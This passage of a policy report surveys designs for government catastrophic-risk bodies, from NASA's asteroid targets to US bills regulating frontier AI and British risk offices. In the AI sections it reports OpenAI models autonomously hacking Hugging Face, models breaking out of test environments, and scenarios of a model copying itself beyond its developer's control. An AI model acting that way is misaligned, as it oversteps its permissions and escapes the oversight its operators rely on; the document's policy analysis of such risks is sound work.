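Independent agencies offer stronger protection, and Congress has two different models to copy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered five-year terms and can order a reactor to shut down. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can only make recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer them in writing within 90 days. Posner's proposed board, which could forbid dangerous research, resembles the nuclear commission, as do some proposals for regulating AI.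 A catastrophic-risk agency modeled on the safety board would be less ambitious, but it would fill a gap in the 2022 Act, which doesn't require anyone to respond to the assessment.

The safety board learns from frequent accidents, though, and a catastrophe agency would have almost no catastrophes to study. It would have to investigate near misses instead, such as laboratory leaks and false warnings of missile attack. That could be valuable, but the departments involved would want to keep many of the details secret.

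Regulators can also grow too close to the industry they oversee. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those jobs in 1974. Fixed terms now protect agency leaders less than they once did. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two employment-dispute boards while their lawsuits continued. The next month he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

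### Asteroid search targets and NASA's planetary defense office

For asteroids, Congress gave an existing agency, NASA, numerical targets with deadlines instead of creating a new body. NASA's first target, adopted in 1998, was to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across within ten years. NASA met that target in 2010, according to a NASA statement in SciTechDaily, about two years late. In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90 percent of those at least 140 metres across by 2020.

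NASA missed that deadline. It had found only about 45 percent by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Even assuming NASA found all of these after 2005, it would not reach 90 percent until about 2045 at the same average pace. In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 metres across on the day it passed well inside the Moon's orbit. In 2020 they discovered another, possibly as large as 200 metres, only after it had passed Earth.

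The main remedy is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat. Many asteroids are hard to see from the ground because they are too dark or hidden in the Sun's glare. NASA revised the project in 2022 because of a shortage of funds, raising its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moving the planned launch from 2026 to 2028. Engineers have since made up some of the delay, and JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. NASA (2026) was still developing the spacecraft in October. The telescope needs to operate for 10 to 12 years to reach the target, so NASA is likely to meet it between 2037 and 2040, at least 17 years late.

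The missed target matters less for global catastrophe than the delay suggests. An object 140 metres across could devastate a region, but only a much larger one could cause worldwide damage, and NASA had found most objects that large by 2010.

Congress could see the failure because the target was measurable. Astronomers can estimate the total number of asteroids by searching part of the sky, then calculate the share not yet found. In 2022 Congress responded by telling NASA to give priority to the telescope and to report every year until it reached 90 percent. A target of this kind would also work for some pandemic measures, such as the number of days needed to produce a vaccine, but not for the number of undiscovered ways to build a dangerous pathogen, because nobody can count them.

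Setting a target doesn't provide the money or staff to meet it, however. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it couldn't afford a new programme to meet the 2005 goal. The agency set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, but as of May 2025 one full-time civil servant oversaw it with help from one contractor. The inspector general had warned about the same weakness in 2014, when one executive was responsible for the whole programme. With so few people in charge, the office has struggled to write the long-range plans that would justify a larger budget. It has still achieved a good deal, including a September 2022 test in which a spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit. NASA accepted the inspector general's six recommendations in full or in part, including stable funding for the telescope and a better management structure for the office.

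### One body for all hazards or one for each

Rumtin Sepasspour makes the fullest argument for dealing with all the hazards together in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Sepasspour is a former Australian government official who co-founded Global Shield, the advocacy group that has pressed for the 2022 Act to be carried out. The report distinguishes two kinds of policy. Overarching policy manages the risks as a set, through shared assessments, warning systems, response plans and public communication. Cross-cutting policy deals with fields such as health care, infrastructure or foreign policy, which affect several risks or are affected by them.

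The argument also rests on shared causes. Sepasspour (2023), in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, traces the threats to drivers such as geopolitical competition, economic growth and new technology. *Hazards with escalation potential*, from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), adds that the worst hazards have similar effects, since they can damage several systems at once and overwhelm the usual ways of coping.

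A central office could also compare the hazards. Suppose asteroids and pandemics have separate offices, and the last $10 million spent on asteroids prevents one expected death a year, while another $10 million for pandemics would prevent 20. Moving the money would save 19 expected lives a year, but the asteroid office has no reason to suggest it, and the pandemic office may not know the asteroid office's figures. A central office would also simplify coordination. Six separate bodies form 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), each of which might need its own arrangements, whereas a central office would need only six, one with each body.

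Global Shield has had at least one success with this approach. Founders Pledge, which helped pay for its launch, says the group worked with Congress to require a new review of continuity-of-operations plans, which agencies use to keep doing essential work in an emergency. The review should be useful whatever the cause of the disaster. It also partly replaces the review of continuity of government that Congress dropped from the 2022 Act.

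The case for separate bodies is strongest on prevention. Willis and colleagues found that the measures for preventing the six hazards had almost nothing in common. An astronomer who can calculate an asteroid's orbit has no special knowledge of laboratory safety. An all-hazards office would have to either hire specialists in every field or rely on generalists.

Separate bodies also make it clearer who is responsible for each hazard. When the asteroid search fell behind, Congress knew which agency to question. The head of an all-hazards office could answer criticism about one neglected hazard by pointing to work on five others. An all-hazards mandate does not guarantee balance either. FEMA has had one for decades, yet federal preparedness money still shifted toward terrorism after 2001.

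The two positions conflict less than their names suggest. Assessment, warning and relief, which make up most of Sepasspour's overarching policy, benefit most from being shared. Specialists are most useful for work such as deflecting asteroids and inspecting laboratories. A small central office could compare the hazards and point out gaps while separate bodies did the technical work. The positions conflict more over shared drivers of risk and cross-cutting policy. Geopolitical competition raises several risks at once, but the State Department and the Pentagon have most of the means to reduce it. An office covering foreign policy, economics, health and culture could comment on almost every government decision but change few of them.

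### Who defines the risks

Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* raises an objection that applies to all of these designs. According to Beard and Hobson (2024) in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, the paper criticizes the field's original outlook, which it calls the "Techno-Utopian Approach", as elitist and limited in its methods. It proposes more participatory and democratic ways of studying the risks, in which researchers are open about their commitments. Beard and Hobson trace that outlook to a small group of transhumanists, who hoped technology would transform human life and feared that AI might destroy it first. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, later brought money and researchers. Beard and Hobson think the field may still pay too much attention to technologies that many of its members want to develop, such as AI and biotechnology.

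For a government body, the objection matters most when staff choose what to count as a catastrophe. For example, the death toll they set as the threshold determines whether the body plans for ordinary pandemics. Someone must also decide how much the living should pay to protect people who don't yet exist. Expertise in volcanoes or viruses doesn't qualify anyone to make these decisions for everyone else.

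People can't vote on how often supereruptions happen, but that reply defends only the technical part of the work. A better reply is that elected legislators wrote the definitions in the 2022 Act and can change them, so the American definitions have more democratic authority than a think tank's, although Congress passed them inside a defense act with little public debate. Defenders of expert control can also point to the need for secrecy, since openly discussing engineered pathogens might give ideas to someone who wanted to make one. A panel of citizens could still debate priorities without seeing the dangerous details.

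Wider participation could also make neglect worse, because people find it hard to take seriously a disaster that nobody remembers. The surveys in which most Americans preferred prevention to relief suggest otherwise, but they covered weather and disease. Nobody knows what a well-informed panel would say about nuclear winter. Organizers could find out cheaply, and researchers already have methods for doing so. In ParEvo, a method Beard and Hobson describe, participants build competing stories about the future together and then evaluate them.

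### Single-hazard bills in the current Congress

Two bills introduced in 2026 would each create or strengthen a body for one group of hazards. One of them, H.R. 8086, would establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the State Department. It had one cosponsor, a Republican, and had not advanced since its introduction on March 25, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (2026).

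The State Department has had a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center since 1988, so the bill would probably give an existing office a firmer legal basis. The center exchanges notices with Russia and other countries, including advance warnings of missile tests, so that radar operators don't mistake a test for an attack. This reduces the chance of an accidental war but does little to prevent a deliberate one. A law would make it harder for a future administration to close the center, which matters more now that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons has expired.

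The other bill is the National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security (NCARS) Act, which deals with extreme weather and other natural hazards. Its sponsors are Representatives Scott Peters and María Elvira Salazar and Senators Chris Coons and Lisa Murkowski, a Democrat and a Republican in each chamber. (Scott Peters is not the senator who sponsored the 2022 Act.) It would amend the National Security Act of 1947 to add a Chief Resilience Officer to the National Security Council, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Endorsement of the National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security* (2026). The bill combines three designs, because this chief officer would work in the White House and lead interagency working groups.

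The Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes much closer supervision than the 2022 Act provides:

- The officer must deliver a national strategy within two years and update it every three.
- Each strategy needs a plan that assigns tasks to particular agencies.
- The public has 60 days to comment on the drafts.
- GAO must regularly assess whether agencies are carrying out the strategy and whether it works.
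- A council with 20 members from outside the federal government, 12 from states, tribes and localities and eight from the private sector, reports every three years on gaps in federal support.

The council partly answers Cremer and Kemp, though the officer would appoint its members and chair it. The bill's powers would expire after ten years, or when GAO submitted its third assessment, if that came sooner. Congress would then have to decide whether the arrangement was worth keeping, but ten years is a short time for work on infrastructure that lasts fifty years.

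The Federation argues that every dollar spent on preparing for hazards saves six in disaster response. That supports spending on preparation, but not necessarily a new coordinator, whose value depends on whether agencies spend the money better as a result. The summary mentions no budget for the officer and no power to overrule an agency. The president would only have to "designate" someone, who could already have another full-time job in government. A president who lost interest could neglect the post as easily as the pandemic office, although GAO's assessments would make the neglect public.

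Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

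## Bills and proposals for a body to manage AI catastrophe

Since late 2024, members of Congress have proposed several federal bodies or programmes devoted to catastrophic AI risk. Most would have more power than DHS has under the 2022 Act, since they could demand information from companies, fine them or stop them from releasing a model. Congress appears not to have passed any of these bills as of early December 2026.

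The bills apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They usually identify such a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and the most common threshold is 10^26.

### A review office in the Commerce Department

Senator Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) on December 19, 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under a Senate-confirmed official with national security experience. The process would have worked as follows:

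1. The office designs a test of whether a model makes it easier to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat than it would be without the model.
2. A developer that wants to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations runs the test and sends the office the results.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it may forbid the release. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

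Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

The third step has a gap, because the bill bans the release of a model that the office has already prohibited but doesn't require developers to wait for the review to finish. Unless Commerce had added that requirement by regulation, a developer could have published a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, while officials were still reading the test results, and no later order could have recalled the copies people had downloaded.

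The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any other risk, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. The office would only have studied "unforeseen challenges" every two years. That Congress ended two weeks after the bill appeared, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* as defunct.

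### A testing programme in the Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would instead put the Energy Department in charge. The department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, would have 90 days to set up a programme of classified testing. Developers above the 10^26 threshold would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. The fine for refusing, or for releasing a model without taking part, would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in the 2024 bill.

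A developer that cooperated fully with the programme could still release a system that the testers thought was dangerous. The testing is meant to inform a later law. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include licensing or a new agency. The programme would also have to prepare options, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

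The bill covers loss of control but defines it very broadly, to include any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". An airline chatbot told to discuss only flights would technically meet this definition if it gave a customer a recipe. The testers would have to decide which of these failures deserved attention, with little guidance from the text. The bill had not moved since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

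### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". That spring, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that mostly respected this limit. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give a legal basis and $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would certify private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

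In July the same two representatives proposed a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation. The duties depend on the developer's size:

- A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow the plan and pay for a yearly audit.
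- A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed verifier must also judge whether its precautions are adequate.

The verifier applies a cost-benefit test, which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. This could permit a lot of risk. At the Transportation Department's value per death, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a tenth of all Americans is an expected loss of about $47.6 billion. A model worth $50 billion to the public would pass, though a verifier could reasonably give more weight to the worst outcomes. The result also depends on who estimates the benefits, because developers have an obvious reason to be generous.

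The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, the Under Secretary would need to lower the computation threshold to keep the public safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects that this may happen and has suggested eventually using a threshold based on what a model can do.

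Two days before Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, it emerged that OpenAI models had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded with a bill requiring developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. The bill would also authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Fines could reach $20 million a day, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, or $7.3 billion a year. A fine of $1 million a day would total $365 million a year, which a company earning tens of billions could treat as a cost of doing business.

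The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released an outline on November 19 and were still seeking expert comments on the text. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety plans, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties, with emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules. The announcement doesn't name the agency that would have this authority or define the danger in numbers, details that will matter more than the general principles.

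| Proposal | Host | Trigger | Main powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | New office in Commerce | 10^26 operations | Forbid release; prison; fines up to $1 million a day | Lapsed January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | New programme in Energy | 10^26 operations | Compulsory testing; fines from $1 million a day | In Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Existing center in Commerce | Over $500 million annual revenue | Certify private auditors | Discussion draft |
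| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | New under secretary in Commerce | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending | Set rules for safety plans; license verifiers | In House committees |
| Kill switch bill, 2026 | Federal government | Risky models | Shut down or restrict models; fines up to $20 million a day | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act, 2026 | Not announced | Frontier models | Civil penalties; emergency power to stop models | Outline only |

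### What counts as an AI catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

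Anthropic has proposed nearly the same threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, refers only to "significant death, injury, or damage" and recommends following the definition in SB 53, a 2025 California law. A confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October gives specific numbers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, and the wording follows California's.

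These thresholds are far below the ones scholars use for a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figures, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, are 200,000 times the death threshold in the AI bills and 10,000 times the damage threshold. A large plane crash kills more than 50 people, and the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage to companies around the world without setting back civilization. The 2022 Act sets no numerical threshold and instead requires the potential to harm or set back human civilization worldwide.

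A regulator needs a lower threshold than a body that only assesses risks. Nobody can tell in advance whether a model that helps someone make a pathogen will contribute to 60 deaths or 6 million. The first steps are the same in both cases, and a government that waited for clear evidence of a threat to civilization would probably act too late.

The disadvantage is a heavier workload. If events ten times as deadly were ten times as rare, there would be 200,000 events that killed at least 50 people for every one that killed at least 10 million. If events a hundred times as deadly were only ten times as rare, there would still be about 450. Both patterns are hypothetical, but under any plausible one the body would spend nearly all its time on events that leave civilization intact.

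The body would also have to examine models before they had harmed anyone, and almost every new frontier model might qualify for review. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that one of the company's 2026 models found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. A model like that could plausibly contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack. If developers submitted 40 models a year to the office proposed in the 2024 bill and each review took the full 90 days, the office would have about ten under review at any time. The bill authorized $50 million but did not make it an annual sum. At $250,000 per employee, that would pay 200 people for one year.

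Incident reports would add to this work. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident don't require harm, and reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. In Anthropic's framework, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some deceptive behaviour also counts. The July hack would probably have been reportable under the FRONTIER Act, but perhaps not under Anthropic's proposal. The broader rule seems better for a body meant to learn from near misses, provided it has enough staff to read the reports.

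Even a low threshold leaves out some large risks. The FRONTIER Act's "single incident" rule excludes damage that builds up through many small events. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it might not cover a military AI system that contributed to a nuclear crisis, no matter how many people were endangered. A body might therefore meet all its duties under the bill without ever considering the catastrophes the 2022 Act covers. Congress could fix this by adding a second, much higher threshold and requiring a separate yearly assessment of the risks above it. The 2025 bill comes closest to this, since it would have the Energy Department help Congress judge whether AI could threaten humanity's existence.

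### Who could stop a model, and when

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, rather than any of these bills, to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), the company thought officials had exaggerated a cybersecurity problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technologies but called this concern vague. The Institute for Law & AI described the result as "a de facto licensing regime". It took no position on whether the order was wise, but argued that Congress urgently needed to write a proper framework for such decisions.

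Anthropic's October draft would make a similar order much harder to issue. Independent evaluators, registered with Commerce, would report a catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release, and no other agency could suspend the model's development or use. The danger would also have to be imminent, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). That condition is harder to apply to a model that could teach someone to make a pathogen than to one already attacking computers, because the pathogen attack might come a year after the release.

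The company's June framework had been less restrictive. It listed court approval as one of several possible safeguards and suggested that, in an emergency, an agency could issue an order immediately, which would expire unless a court upheld it. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders without making officials wait for a ruling while a dangerous model was in use.

The bills of 2024 and 2025 apply their bans only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, but a model can do harm before then. Jacobs said companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies, and a ban on release would come too late to prevent that. The FRONTIER Act goes a little further by requiring developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally.

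Amodei proposed earlier intervention in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The essay outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Blocking training is the strongest of these powers and the hardest to use well, since officials would have to predict what a model could do before it existed. They could base the prediction on earlier models and planned computation, but a developer could dispute almost any forecast.

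Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made the most restrictive proposal, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. TechSpot reported that developers who broke Sanders's rules could face 20 years in prison.

All these powers concern prevention. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that someone must also prepare for prevention to fail. A public authority would keep a registry of possible crises, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. A panel of independent experts with rotating membership would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan setting out what would make them act and what they would then do, and the authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. The idea is untested, but it is cheap compared with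 licensing. It would also give a risk body useful work on AI emergencies, which RAND, in its assessment for DHS, had considered too uncertain to plan for.

### A commission or a select committee

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, wants Congress to work out the government's role before it settles on a regulator. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of business, including AI developers. They would answer four questions:

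- What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it need to build?
- What are the duties of companies that develop or use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should companies, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird's precedents are only partly encouraging. A commission set up after the Cold War advised the intelligence agencies to pay more attention to threats such as terrorism. It reported in 1996, but its good advice did not lead to enough action before the attacks of September 11, 2001. After the attacks, the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, gathered a task force that within six months produced a plan for sharing intelligence. Agencies began using the plan while the official 9/11 Commission was still at work. This is better evidence that a group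 can produce useful advice quickly, but the task force was private and the country had just been attacked.

An obvious objection to a commission is that it gives Congress an excuse to wait. Baird wanted it to start at once so that the new Congress could act by the spring of 2027. If Congress created it in February and appointing members took two months, the first report would arrive in October. To avoid this delay, Baird proposes that Congress immediately require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies while the commission works on the rest. That largely meets the objection, but only if Congress can pass those measures, which are among the most disputed parts of the bills.

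A select committee would keep the work inside Congress. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress recommends a joint committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The think tank considers this threat too urgent for the usual process. Baird is a senior fellow there, so the two proposals are not entirely independent. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has also proposed a bipartisan select committee, and Lieu has privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders.

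Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that some members worried the committee would take work from existing committees, but most people he spoke to thought the idea had wide support. One senior Democrat liked it because other members' staff would no longer have to learn so much about AI. But the rest of Congress would still have to vote on whatever the committee recommended. A committee could draft a law faster than a commission, particularly if Congress let it send bills to the floor, but neither could inspect a model or stop its release.

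### Arguments over a new regulator

Critics from different political camps warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Strict rules can help the largest companies because they can afford the lawyers and auditors needed to comply. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by placing its heaviest duties on very large developers.

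Consumer groups and unions worry that companies will weaken the rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the Obernolte–Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that it would override stronger state laws and leave companies with a single, weaker standard, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by letting states pass stricter laws. Anthropic's framework would let Congress override state laws only with a rigorous federal system, and only on the subjects that system covers.

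Companies already influence how bills are drafted. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to agreeing on a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which cites the news outlet Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop models. Requiring disclosure would have made the bill stricter, while removing that power would have made it weaker, so this isn't a simple case of regulatory capture. But it suggests that one company's objections can delay a bill that senior senators of both parties support.

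The choice of evaluators presents a similar danger, because an auditor that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to criticize that developer. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and require GAO to report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent. In its framework, Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would do more than disclosure rules, since an evaluator would no longer need to please a developer to win its business.

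The Trump administration has mainly objected that heavy restrictions could weaken the United States in competition with China. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the kill switch bill, replied that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*. This slogan does little to answer the objection. How much a delay would hurt competitiveness depends on which step the government delays. A 90-day review before release postpones sales, but the developer can keep doing research. Amodei's waiting period would slow the research. If a new generation of models took six months to develop, a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen that time by a third to a half, unless the developer found other useful work during the wait.

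The 2024 bill would also have covered foreign models available to people in the United States, so American companies would not have been at a disadvantage in their own market. But no American law can slow a Chinese laboratory's work in China, so Baird also wants an agreement with Beijing.

Opponents of a new body would rather rely on existing agencies, as the White House recommended in March. A drug regulator knows more about medicine than a new AI office would. But one general-purpose model can help with medicine, hacking and weapons, and no existing regulator is responsible for the model itself. Baird adds that the standards institute that houses the Commerce center builds consensus and has no regulatory role. The June order shows that Commerce can act under existing law, but also that the law is crude, since a control meant for exports ended access for every user. Giving the new powers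 to an existing department, as most of the bills propose, would still save time. But Commerce also promotes American business, so its AI office would need some protection from the rest of the department.

### How likely experts thought federal action

Experts were pessimistic before the events of 2026. For the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy using the Delphi method, a structured way of gathering expert judgments. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the specialists judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measures were.

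They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and they became more doubtful about most measures over successive rounds. They ranked voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising measures, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on states, companies and nonprofits.

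The states' experience fits this view. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that by June 2026 the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. But 24 people are a small sample, and they answered more than a year before the July hack. Their forecast is useful for understanding the ordinary obstacles in Congress, but it is a poor guide to how Congress acts after an alarming incident.

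### Congress after the warnings of September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

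On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders urging them to act on recent "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". The signers included sponsors of rival bills, among them Obernolte, Lieu and Beyer (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). They asked leaders to advance the bills that were ready but did not favor any one of them.

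The leaders showed little urgency. The House had only a few working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson used some of them for a narrow bill on data centers. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027. Some members remained unconvinced. The senior Democrat who liked the idea of a select committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought extreme predictions usually damaged a person's credibility. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

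*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counts 42 members of the next Senate and 120 of the next House who had made statements by November that took catastrophic AI risk seriously. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, got the top grade, and Schumer got the second-highest. The count is rough because an AI model did the first grading and Amram checked the House results less thoroughly than the Senate ones. It also doesn't show how many of these members had changed their minds since the summer. Even if all of them voted for the same bill, they would be 18 votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate and 98 short of a House majority.

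The warnings seem to have affected the content of proposals more than the number of votes for any one of them. In July, Trahan and Obernolte emphasized transparency, audits and incident reports. The November outline from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer puts much more emphasis on stopping dangerous models, and has the backing of a Republican who had not signed the September letter.

The measures that have taken effect came from states and the president. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California's law was already in place when Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, shortly before the White House issued an executive order on AI security. Trump later announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary pact with AI companies that is only "morally binding". In Congress, the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early September,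 according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It will lapse in January 2027 along with the other pending bills, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

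## Risk bodies in other countries and at the United Nations

Since 2021, a parliamentary committee and a public inquiry have each urged the British government to set up an independent body for extreme risks. By December 2026 it appeared not to have done so, and had instead reorganized its existing offices. Wales and Finland have institutions meant to represent the future, but neither institution deals mainly with catastrophes. At the United Nations, governments replaced a proposed plan for responding to global emergencies with a request for further consideration.

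### An independent risk office for Britain

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, appointed a committee on risk planning in October 2020. Its twelve members included Des Browne, the former defence secretary, and the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER. They questioned 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the confidential document on which the public National Risk Register is based.

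*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, found that officials kept too much secret, sought outside criticism only occasionally, and neglected unlikely disasters with severe effects. One group of public agencies was supposed to check the government's risk assessment but could not see all of it, because some members lacked security clearance. Ministers had also suspended the cabinet subcommittee for such threats in July 2019, about six months before the pandemic. The government's 2017 risk register had suggested that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. In January 2023 Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the committee, contrasted that forecast with about 211,000 deaths in the pandemic, according to Hansard (2023), the record of parliamentary debates.

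The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the ministries, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would assess how well the country could withstand disasters, set standards and audit the government's preparations. It could also commission research, and it would keep a digital library of lessons from past emergencies and exercises.

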